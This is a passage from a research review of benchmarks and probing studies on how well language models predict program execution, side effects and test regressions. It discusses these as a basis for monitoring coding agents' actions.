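GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76 percent when the researchers renamed the variables or rewrote the code without changing its behavior. If the model had worked out each answer from the code, new variable names should have made little difference. A likely explanation is that it had seen the benchmark, or something close to it, in training. It also fits this explanation that GPT-5.2 lost its advantage on the original inputs with a reworded prompt, scoring 76.2 percent on them and 76.0 percent on the altered ones.

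The comparison between models is less reliable, because Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning, and reasoning strongly affects these scores. But Gemini 3 Pro's results show that a model can reliably predict what short functions will do on inputs that are not in the benchmark.

### Errors that the prompt does not mention

Some of the altered inputs made a function fail, and the researchers collected more than 800 of these cases in a separate test. CRUXEval's original prompt tells the model to complete a statement with the literal value the function returns, and does not mention errors. Spiess and colleagues added an instruction to give the type and message of any exception, Python's term for an error that interrupts a program, along with one example. In another version, they also told the model to track the type of every variable.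 The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model named the right exception:

| Model | Original prompt | Told about exceptions | Told about exceptions and types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6 | 98.2 | 98.9 |

GPT-5.2's score rose from 15 to 81 percent once the prompt mentioned errors, so the model could work out most of them and its low score mostly reflected the original prompt. With that prompt, it may not have computed the error, or it may have computed it and then made up a value because the format called for one. Its text can't show which happened, but its activations might. The format did allow a correct answer, since GPT-5 Nano named the right error in 72 percent of cases with the same prompt.

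Coding agents usually work under prompts like the original one, where the user asks for a bug fix or a settings file and doesn't mention caches or deletions. So if an agent never mentions a deletion in its reasoning, that is weak evidence that the model could not have predicted it. A model that predicts a deletion when asked also may not do so when it is only trying to finish a job.

Asking about exceptions can also cause false alarms. On inputs that ran normally, the prompt about exceptions and types lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 81 to 76 percent. In about 4 percent of the cases it had previously got right, it predicted an error that did not occur. The other two models did not get worse.

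### Familiar symbols with new meanings

A model can also predict correctly by relying on what similar code normally does. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, September 2026) tested this by changing the language. The researchers gave models a program along with the grammar and formal rules of a small C-like language, and asked them whether the program was valid and, if not, which rule it broke. They started from 491 valid programs and made five broken versions of each, with errors such as a division by zero or an undeclared variable.

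They then changed the rules in two ways. In the swapped version, familiar operators exchange meanings, so `+` subtracts and `3045 * 0` is a division by zero. In the other version, unfamiliar symbols replace the usual operators and keywords. The strongest model, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, had these accuracies under one of the two formats in which the researchers wrote the rules:

| Programs | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
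|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, median 19 lines | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Machine-generated, median 786 lines | 89 | 58 | 68 |

Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on what they learned in training instead of systematically applying the rules they are given. The swapped results support this, since the model did worst when the old meaning of a symbol conflicted with the new one. But the conclusion is too strong for the best model on short programs. New symbols lowered its score there by only one point, so it could apply unfamiliar rules when they didn't conflict with what it had learned. Under the other rule format, new symbols lowered its score by ten points.

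The test is a limited measure of how well models predict execution. A `break` outside a loop is visible in the text, so a model can find it without following the program's execution. The scoring also counts an answer as wrong if it describes the error correctly but cites the wrong rule number. The researchers tested only open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

What a command does can also depend on the project. `make clean` usually deletes temporary build files, but it does whatever the project's own build file specifies. A model that relies on the usual meaning will be right in most projects, but it will mispredict the effects where a project defines the command differently, even if the build file is in its context. The Prisma command that emptied a live database may be an example.

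### Values in the middle of a run

The October benchmark, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, uses larger programs and tests predictions of intermediate values as well as final output. It has 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contest problems. Each case has four questions. In two, the model predicts the final output, first for an input that produces a short run and then for one that produces a longer run. In the other two, it predicts the values of certain variables during the longer run, once inside a loop and once just after it. The models had no tools and could not run code.

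One case processes a string S of zeros and ones. Slightly condensed, its main loop is:

```
cnt0 = cnt1 = ans = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        dp0, dp1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        dp0, dp1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    ans += dp1
    cnt0, cnt1 = dp0, dp1
print(ans)
```

For the short input `00110`, the loop runs five times and the program prints 9. The long input is `01` repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times, and the program prints 251,502. A model can get this answer without following all those steps. The total is 2 after one `01`, 6 after two, 12 after three and 20 after four. After k repetitions it is k(k + 1), and 501 × 502 is 251,502. The paper notes more generally that a model may simulate the updates, derive a formula or recognize the algorithm, and that its accuracy doesn't show which it did.

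The question about the middle of the loop is harder to answer with a shortcut. It asks for three variables after 501 characters, when `ans` is 63,250 and `cnt1` and `dp1` are both 500. Across the benchmark, the models answered such questions much less accurately:

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
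| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

Some of the decline is unrelated to tracking values. The questions about variables require several numbers in a set format, and the longer inputs also change which branches run and how large the numbers get. The scores come from models from October 2026 or earlier, and stronger models may do better. Still, for every model with high reasoning, a correct final output poorly predicted whether the model could also give the intermediate values.

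In the bottom row, GPT-5.6 Sol used minimal reasoning, so it had to do most of the calculation internally, and it was right about values inside the loop less than 8 percent of the time. A coding agent that writes a command without much reasoning first is in a similar position. Its activations probably don't contain an exact prediction of what a long script will do, but researchers could still find a rough one, for example that some file will change.

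Predicting what code in real projects will do is harder still. In *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 questions about tests in 12 large Python projects and recorded the answers from actual runs. The models could browse the code but not run it. The best of them, GPT-5.4, answered 38 percent correctly in September. For single tests, it correctly answered 48 percent of questions about the values of variables and objects, but only 7 percent of questions about which earlier assignment each value came from.

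Scoring required an exact match, which is harsh when the answer is a long list. However, the researchers read 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and found that 93 percent were substantially wrong, not just badly formatted or slightly off. Models sometimes found the right part of the code but still gave the wrong values, partly because they overlooked the side effects of constructors, the code that runs when a program creates an object. This resembles missing the rearranged list in `best_score`, where the model follows the program's main steps but misses a change made along the way.

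### Meta's Code World Model

Most language models learn what code does indirectly, from code itself and from what people write about it. Meta tried to teach it directly. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) introduced the Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters and trained partly on records of Python programs as they ran. Each record, called an execution trace, lists the lines that ran and the values of the local variables at each step. The training data included traces of more than 120 million functions. For `best_score`, a simplified trace would be:

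```
line                          local variables afterwards
scores.sort()                 scores = [70, 80, 95]
write_file("scores.txt", …)   scores = [70, 80, 95]
return scores[-1]             returns 95
```

The trace shows the rearranged list, because `scores` is a local variable of the function, but not what happened to the file. The Meta team writes of its traces that "we disregard global variables and external side effects", so training on them could teach a model a lot about local variables but almost nothing about how a program changes files on disk.

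To find out whether the traces helped, the team trained smaller models of 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of data. It tested them on CRUXEval and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for agents to fix:

| Training data | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub pull requests | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
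| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

The traces greatly improved the prediction of outputs but did not improve bug fixing. Perhaps fixing these bugs seldom requires exact prediction, or perhaps the model does not use this ability when it works as an agent. The second possibility is the reason to test whether a model uses information about execution separately from whether that information can be read from the model.

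The agent sessions in the last row relate more directly to side effects. They record 3 million attempts by an agent to fix bugs with shell commands and edits, and the model learned to predict both the agent's actions and the computer's output. Meta's model card, *Code World Model (CWM)*, says the training helped the model represent "how code and commands affect the state of a program or system". The tests support this claim for prediction, but they measure only what the model writes, not what its activations contain.

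*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines the full-size model's errors. Strings made up 46 percent of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73 percent of the model's wrong predictions. The model was right 25 percent of the time on five nested string operations, but made no mistakes in 70 trials with five nested operations on numbers, lists or other types of data. Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, which can turn the same characters into different tokens depending on the surrounding text. File paths are also strings, so this weakness could affect predictions about which file a program will change, although Rahmani did not test that.

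In another experiment, the model had to follow a long series of swaps between five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mainly because it wrote down the wrong next command and then applied that command correctly. When Rahmani supplied the right command at each step, the model was still 90 percent accurate after 128 steps. A model that monitors an agent's session would have this easier task, since the log contains the commands that ran.

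### Files, networks and deletions

These tests barely cover changes outside a program's memory. Taherkhani and colleagues compare ten benchmarks of execution prediction, including their own, across seven kinds of behavior, such as loops, exceptions and the values of variables. None of the seven concerns files or network connections. Self-contained functions are easier to test because they give the same answer on every machine and don't depend on particular files.

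Models that simulate a terminal come closer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents models trained to predict what a computer will show after an agent acts. For the terminal, the model receives a description of the machine, the earlier commands and the next one, and its instructions include tracking side effects. In one example, the simulated machine has only 2 GB of free disk space, so the model should predict that installing a large package will fail partway and that a later check will show a full disk. In the accompanying benchmark, a judge compares each prediction with what the environment returned in a real session.

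That judge sees only the visible output, and many destructive commands print nothing. `rm -rf build` and `rm -rf src` usually both show only a new prompt, even if one deletes temporary files and the other deletes the project. A model could predict both screens perfectly without estimating what was lost. The deletion would affect its score only if a later command, such as a file listing, revealed it.

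*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (October 2026) describes a case in which an agent creates a script of about 80 lines, `/app/intrusion_detector.sh`, by typing it into the terminal. The lasting effect is a new file, but the hard part to predict was how the terminal would display the typed lines, each after a `>` sign. The study's system, which keeps a record of the workspace and of how terminals behave, scored 90 on this case, while a model prompted directly scored 30. The system's record of earlier changes should help it make predictions about files, but its advantage here came from knowing a display convention.

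*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (October 2026) compares a project's files before and after an agent's run and counts the files that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked. It does not ask for predictions, but the same comparison could score them if the model listed the files it expected to change before each command and researchers checked the list against the disk. They would have to keep some incidental changes that *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* leaves out, because these are the most useful cases for a study of side effects. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* discards caches that programs create as they run, and its researchers inspect changes to non-code files by hand to check that the agent intended them.

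## A small model that tracks the state of a simulated robot world

To find out what a model computes while it writes a program, researchers have to read its activations. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, did this with a small model that writes instructions for a simulated robot. They say they were the first to look for the states of a running program inside a language model. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, repeated the experiment with longer programs and more detailed probes. The figures below come from the 2024 paper unless marked 2023.

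### The robot and its language

Karel is a teaching language from Stanford in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The grids in this study have eight squares on each side and contain obstacles and markers. The language has five instructions:

- `move` takes the robot one square forward, unless an obstacle blocks it.
- `turnLeft` and `turnRight` rotate it by 90 degrees on the spot.
- `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add a marker to the robot's square or remove one.

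Jin and Rinard left out loops and conditions, so each program is a plain list of instructions. A Karel program returns no value and only changes the robot's situation or the grid, so its side effects are its whole meaning.

Suppose the robot starts out facing east, with an obstacle two squares ahead. The table follows a program of four instructions, with positions counted in squares east and north of the start:

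| After | Position | Direction | Obstacle directly ahead | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 0) | east | no | none |
| `move` | (1, 0) | east | yes | none |
| `putMarker` | (1, 0) | east | yes | one at (1, 0) |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0) | north | no | one at (1, 0) |
| `move` | (1, 1) | north | no | one at (1, 0) |

Each training text contained five pairs of grids, written out square by square, and then a program that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For the program above, the text would show the first and last rows of the table but not the three rows between them. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch, solely to predict the next token. They then gave it new pairs of grids and had it write a program for them. By the end of training, 92.4 percent of its programs produced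 the right result for all five pairs.

### Pairing hidden states with world states

While the trained model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard ran each instruction as it appeared and recorded two things at every step:

```
hidden state i  = model(grids, instructions 1 … i−1)
instruction i   = the most likely next token
world state i   = result of running instruction i in world state i−1
```

The researchers averaged the hidden state over the model's layers to get 1,024 numbers, then trained probes to predict world state i from them. The hidden state at step i exists before the model has written instruction i. In the example, the activations that produce the first `move` are paired with the robot already standing one square to the east. So even the "current" state in this study is the effect of a command the model is about to write, which is what an approver would want to know.

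The probes predicted the robot's position relative to its start, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle, but they did not predict markers. This omission matters here because dropping a marker is the closest thing in this world to writing a file, while the robot's movements are more like changing the current folder.

Jin and Rinard combined the three accuracies into one score, their geometric mean. At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2 percent, a probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1 percent, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3 percent. These scores are hard to judge on their own because four of the five possible instructions leave the robot where it is. After one instruction of a random program, the answer "still at the start" would be right at least 80 percent of the time.

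How the probes' scores changed during training is more informative. For the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, and only about 10 percent were correct. At one point it answered every request with nine `pickMarker` instructions. The probes' scores were erratic then and sometimes high, because a probe can easily learn what one program does. In the next quarter, the programs became varied but were still mostly wrong, and the probes' scores fell to their lowest point. In the last quarter, the share of correct programs rose from 25 to over 90 percent, and the probes' scores rose with it. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's score accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the model's success. But many things improve together while a model trains, so this correlation does not show that the model succeeds because it tracks the robot.

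### States further ahead

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the world one and two instructions beyond the one the model was about to write. For comparison, they calculated how often a predictor would be right if it had the true current state and assumed that nothing would change:

| Predictor | Current state | One further | Two further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
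| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| True current state, no change | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only one probe beat the comparison, by 1.7 points. The comparison is demanding because the probes have to read the current state from the activations and sometimes get it wrong. The probes' scores also fall more slowly than the comparison's, which suggests that the activations contain some information about later steps. The 2023 result was clearer, though it covered only the robot's direction. Jin and Rinard calculated that the current direction alone could predict the direction two steps later at most 40.7 percent of the time. When the probe for the current direction was right, the probe for two steps later was right 61.0 percent of the time.

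They conclude that the model encodes what it "intends" to write. Part of this signal may have a simpler explanation, because the prompt contains the finished grids. Near the end of a program, the state two steps ahead is often the finished one, so a probe could do well by decoding the goal.

In a further experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced the finished grids with empty ones and had the model read random programs instead of writing its own. The best probe's score for two steps ahead fell to 53.9 percent. Some of that drop was inevitable because the text does not determine a random program's next instruction. The same type of probe still scored 82.5 percent on the state produced by the instructions so far, compared with 85.6 percent in the normal setting. The model could therefore track what had already happened without seeing the goal, though its information about future states may have depended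 on seeing it.

### Reassigning the meanings of instructions

If the activations hold only the starting grids and a list of instructions, the probes, rather than the model, might be interpreting the programs. Shuffling the labels would not test this, because it also destroys the rules that connect a program to its states.

Jin and Rinard instead kept the programs and the activations and changed what the instructions mean. In the "flip" version, left and right turns trade places. In the "adversarial" version, `move` and `putMarker` turn the robot left, `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right, and `turnRight` moves it forward. The four-instruction program then has these results:

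| After | True meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (1, 0), east | (0, 0), north |
| `putMarker` | (1, 0), east | (1, 0), east | (0, 0), west |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0), north | (1, 0), south | (0, 0), north |
| `move` | (1, 1), north | (1, −1), south | (0, 0), west |

They trained new probes to predict the new states from the old activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn one set of meanings as easily as another. If they held the robot's true state, a probe for the new meanings would have a harder job. For the current state, the scores were:

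| Probe | True meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes always scored higher on the true meanings than on meanings the model had never encountered. This counts strongly against the idea that the model stores a neutral list and the probe does all the interpreting. But the largest probe still scored 76.1 percent on the unfamiliar meanings, so the probe either does a good deal of the interpreting or can translate from one set of states to the other.

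The control assumes that the original and adversarial meanings are equally hard to learn, but the adversarial ones may be harder. Four of the five adversarial instructions turn the robot, compared with two in real Karel, so there are more changes of direction to follow. Jin and Rinard later wrote in *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) that the baselines in their first study "fail to satisfy the requirements of a valid baseline". Their stricter test rotates the meanings of `move`, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` among themselves. The random programs use all the instructions equally often, so the two versions of the language are equally hard, and any gap between them must come from what the model learned.

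The gap remained. For states after 6 to 10 instructions, which the training text had shown as finished grids, it was about 12 points with one hidden layer and 15 with two. For shorter and longer programs, whose results the training text had never shown, it was about 4 and 7 points. But the gap was close to zero when they swapped only left and right. They explain that this swap usually just mirrors the robot's path, so a probe can easily convert the true state into the mirrored one. This explanation is plausible, and it means a small gap under this control is weak evidence that a model tracks nothing.

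Neither control tests whether the model uses the robot's state to choose its next instruction. Rinard acknowledges in the MIT News article *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question." Testing this would require intervening on the state that the activations encode.

### How far the robot world is from a workspace

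The whole robot world fits in the prompt, while a coding agent often lacks facts about its workspace. The robot model was also trained only for this task, which mostly requires tracking the robot. An agent fixing a bug has to compute many other things, and the finding does not show that its model would also track files. Later researchers therefore trained probes on agents that edit real code.

The study also does not separate intended effects from incidental ones. The request specifies the whole finished grid, so a program that leaves any visible extra change is wrong. The exception is markers on the robot's own square, which the robot hides and which Jin and Rinard ignore when they check a program. A program could leave three unwanted markers under the robot and still count as correct. Those markers would be an incidental effect, but the probes did not cover markers.

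### Models trained on ordinary code

A year before the first robot study, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*. They trained linear probes on models such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, which had learned from real functions in languages like Java and Python. The probes recovered a lot of information about the structure of code. For example, a probe on CodeT5 detected whether a variable was in scope with an error rate of 1.4 percent.

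In a harder task, the probes had to distinguish 550 correct solutions from 384 wrong ones, all submitted by people to one programming contest problem. The probes' error rates were mostly between 22 and 27 percent, close to those of a simple classifier that only counted which tokens appeared. Troshin and Chirkova concluded that the models "lack a deeper semantic understanding of code".

Size does not explain the difference, since the largest of the earlier models had 400 million parameters and the robot model had 350 million. The training text probably matters more. Every program in the robot study came with examples of what it does, while the earlier models saw mostly code and comments. The studies also tested different things. A solution is correct only if it works for every possible input, and a model could follow one run accurately without being able to judge that. So the two findings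 are compatible. Together they suggest that models learn to track effects when their training text shows those effects, and would learn little from a deletion whose result the text doesn't show.

### Larger models and removed objects

Larger models do not necessarily keep a running record of the world. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models of up to 70 billion parameters on short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists the contents of every box, gives instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with an unfinished sentence about what one box contains.

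The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations just before the answer. The first predicted which box each object was in. On CodeLlama-13B, it was right less than 30 percent of the time for objects that the text mentioned, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. The second predicted only whether an object was in the box in question, and it was right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model apparently gathers what it needs about one box when the question arrives, instead of tracking the contents of all seven. If coding agents work the same way, a probe for one particular file may succeed where a probe for everything a command changes would fail.

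Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles removal by marking the removed object, which makes the model less likely to name that object later, whichever box the question is about. A probe could read the removal at both the object word and the box number in the instruction. Erasing the signal at the object word made the model name the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, so the model did not appear to use the signal there.

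If a model marks only the object as removed, and not the box it came from, it should make mistakes when two boxes hold the same kind of thing, and the models did. After an instruction to remove the pill from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B also left out the pill in Box 3 in 56 percent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27 percent. Software projects often contain files with the same name, such as a `config.json` in several folders, so an agent with this weakness could lose track of which one it had deleted. Tang and colleagues did not test file paths, and their models answered without reasoning first.

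*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models handle plain assignments such as `x = 4` well. They do much worse on long sequences of updates like `x = x + 5` or `x = y`, where each new value depends on an earlier one.

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay between information about Python variables becoming readable in a model and becoming usable. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and every program had a single digit as its answer. At each layer, the researchers tested whether a linear probe could read the answer. They also moved the hidden state into a prompt without the code, to test whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from it. On average, the probe succeeded 10.7 layers before this second test did, a gap of over a third of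 the model's depth. When the programs had three levels of function calls instead of one, the probe first found the answer at about the same layer, but the share of cases in which the answer ever became usable fell from about 79 to 40 percent.

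## Detecting broken tests in a coding agent's activations

Ordinary software often comes with tests, though it has no single state like the robot's position for a probe to predict. Each test passes or fails, and a linear probe can use that result as its label. Researchers first used tests to study whether a model's activations show that a single function is correct. More recently, they have used them to study whether a coding agent's activations show that its edits broke something that used to work.

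### Correct and incorrect functions

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. One wrong solution looks reasonable but loops over the odd positions instead. CodeLlama 7B assigned it a higher probability than a correct solution.

They looked for a better signal inside the models by pairing correct and incorrect solutions to the same tasks, recording the activations at the last token of each, and taking the main direction in which the two differed. They scored each new program by how far its activations lay along this direction. Using this score, they picked the correct solution from a set of one correct and three wrong ones in 41 to 61 percent of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Random picks were right 28 to 31 percent of the time, slightly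 above the expected 25.

The correct candidate was always the benchmark's own reference solution, though, and language models had written the wrong ones, so a direction could score well by separating reference solutions from generated code. On the benchmark BigCodeBench, the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability was the reference solution only about 5 percent of the time, which suggests that the reference solution also differed from the others in style. This cue was absent when the models ranked ten of their own solutions, and the gain could then be small. On the HumanEval benchmark, Mistral's top choice was right for 41.3 percent of tasks, against 38.0 percent for a random choice.

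Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to remove such cues. They made small changes to correct solutions, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and kept the versions that failed their tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction trained on these pairs of correct and broken solutions separated other such pairs with high accuracy. But it did not work for choosing among the original four candidates, as one would expect if that choice depended partly on style.

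### Predictions before any code exists

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming problems to a small Qwen model and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, before it had written any code. A linear probe on these activations predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests.

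Prompt length alone reached 0.657. To remove this cue, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicted each of the 2,560 activation values from the length of the prompt, and kept only what the line did not explain:

```
adjusted h_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j × prompt length)
```

The probe still scored 0.842, so it was not just measuring length. It also cannot have been detecting a bug, because there was no program yet. This suggests that the activations contain an estimate of how hard the problem is for this model.

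An estimate of task difficulty can produce a high AUROC without any information about a particular program. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of an agent that attempted two tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. If a predictor gives every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9, it ranks 81 of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run correctly and one wrongly. The other 18 pairs are ties between runs of the same task. The predictor's AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though its scores don't distinguish the failed runs of either task from the successful ones.

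Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, separated the two kinds of information by having models write several solutions to each problem. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder-30B:

| Where the probe reads the activations | All solutions | Solutions to the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 |
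| End of the finished code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| After a request to judge the code | 0.886 | 0.553 |

The finished code barely improved the overall score, so this probe mostly detected the problem. The code helped only modestly to distinguish solutions to the same problem. A probe on another model, gpt-oss-20b, did this better, scoring 0.781 at the end of the code, but its score fell to 0.623 when it was trained on a different programming language.

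The second column matters more to someone deciding whether to allow a particular edit, because they already know the task and want to know what the edit will do.

### Labelling every edit

Unlike a model reading a single function, a coding agent keeps changing the code it works on and sees only parts of it. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest probing study of this situation. Two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, attempted 500 real programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified and 731 from SWE-Bench-Pro, with up to ten attempts per task. The 22,714 runs had a median of 52 steps but only two edits.

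The researchers saved a copy of the project after every edit and labelled it with four properties:

- **Well-formedness:** the code parses or compiles.
- **Full correctness:** the code passes the benchmark's whole test suite.
- **Partial correctness:** fewer tests fail than at the start of the task.
- **Regression:** at least one test that passed at the start now fails.

They describe the regression label as a way to find out whether activations carry "a signal about side effects of an edit". In this report's terms, the change to the source file is an intended effect, and the broken test is usually evidence of an incidental one. For example, an agent might change the function a program uses to read dates and break the export feature, which uses the same function.

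The label describes the state of the project, however, and not what the latest edit did. In this made-up run, three tests fail at the start:

| Step | What the edit does | Tests failing | Partial correctness | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 3 | no | no |
| 12 | Fixes two tests, breaks an old one | 2 | yes | yes |
| 20 | Fixes the third test | 1 | yes | yes |
| 31 | Repairs the old test | 0 | yes | no |

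The edit at step 20 breaks nothing, but the regression label stays positive because the old test still fails. Each label applies to everything the model writes until the next edit, so steps 13 to 19 have the labels from step 12. Most of the labelled text therefore comes after the damage, but an approver needs a warning beforehand.

Silva and colleagues recorded the activations at every fifth token the models wrote, at five of the 40 layers, and trained a separate linear probe for each property and layer. They put all runs of a task in the same data split, so no probe was tested on a task it was trained on. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.50 and 0.51.

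### Scores by property and layer

These are the AUROCs at the best layer for each probe:

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.571 | 0.779 | 0.587 | 0.737 |
| Full correctness | 0.727 | 0.732 | 0.828 | 0.832 |
| Partial correctness | 0.708 | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.841 |
| Regression | 0.678 | 0.745 | 0.721 | 0.792 |

The probe scores low for well-formedness on Verified because more than 92 percent of the labels there are positive, which leaves it few examples of broken syntax to learn from.

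The regression scores vary by layer as follows:

| Model and benchmark | Layer 1 | Layer 11 | Layer 21 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna, Verified | 0.548 | 0.645 | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.603 |
| Laguna, Pro | 0.682 | 0.736 | 0.737 | 0.745 | 0.725 |
| Qwen, Verified | 0.533 | 0.594 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.681 |
| Qwen, Pro | 0.713 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.732 |

On Pro, a probe on the first layer already picks up most of the signal. The model has done very little processing by then, so the probe is probably using something simple, such as the programming language, since Pro covers several. On Verified, a first-layer probe performs close to chance and middle-layer probes do much better, so they detect something the model computes after the first layer.

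The researchers also trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other. The regression probes at layer 21 scored between 0.62 and 0.75, a loss of 0.04 to 0.11, while those at layer 1 scored only 0.46 to 0.58. The simple cues were therefore mostly specific to one benchmark, but the middle layers contain something more general. This is the study's best evidence that the probes detect more than the quirks of a dataset.

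### Simpler explanations for the signal

Even a general signal may not be an estimate of what an edit broke, because a probe could do well by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Before the first edit, no old test can have stopped passing, so the regression label is negative by definition, and Silva and colleagues included this part of each run. If half of the recorded tokens came before the first edit and 30 percent of the rest had a positive label, a probe that detected only whether an edit had happened would have an AUROC of about 0.79. The real proportions may differ, but the test should be repeated on only the tokens after the first edit to check for this effect.

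The agents also ran tests as they worked. If an agent edits a file, runs the tests and reads that one has failed, its later activations will contain that fact. Remembering the failure is useful, but it is different from working out from the code that the edit would break a test, and it gives an approver no information that isn't already in the log. To separate the two, researchers could use only the tokens between an edit and the next test output.

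Task difficulty is another possible cue. Some projects have tests that break easily, and a probe could learn to recognize those projects. Keeping each task in one part of the data does not prevent this, because different tasks can come from the same project.

Two other studies suggest how strong such cues can be. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, tried to predict which agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified would fail. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same task reached an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the agent's text so far reached about 0.62. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reanalysed Silva's runs on the same benchmark, using activations from the first ten turns. At best, a linear probe identified the project almost perfectly. But among runs of the same task, their probes predicted success with an average AUROC of only 0.51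 for both models.

This does not refute the regression result, since predicting whether a run will eventually succeed is different from detecting whether a test is broken now, and the first ten turns may be too early to predict success. But it shows that activations from these runs contain a lot of information about the project and, early on, very little about how a particular attempt will turn out. The regression probe needs to be tested in the same way, by comparing attempts at one task or versions of the code within one run.

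### Predicting later edits

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the labels up to 50 steps ahead. For full correctness in Laguna's runs, the AUROC on Verified started at about 0.77, fell to about 0.55 at 25 steps, and then levelled off at about 0.52. On Pro, it started at about 0.82, fell to about 0.65 at 25 steps, and then levelled off at about 0.60. They conclude that the agents represent programs they have not yet written, and call the distance over which this prediction works the "latent programming horizon".

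The scores have a less striking explanation. Because agents edit rarely, the label 25 steps from now is often the same as the label today, and a probe that reads only the present will predict it fairly well. Suppose that such a probe has an AUROC of A for the current label, that both labels are equally common, and that a fraction f of each will have changed after k steps. If the probe knows nothing about which ones will change, its AUROC for the future label is:

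```
AUROC in k steps = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(A − 0.5)
```

With A at 0.82 and a quarter of the labels changing, this gives 0.66, close to the 0.65 on Pro at 25 steps. The estimate of difficulty could also contribute, since code for a hard task tends to be wrong both now and later.

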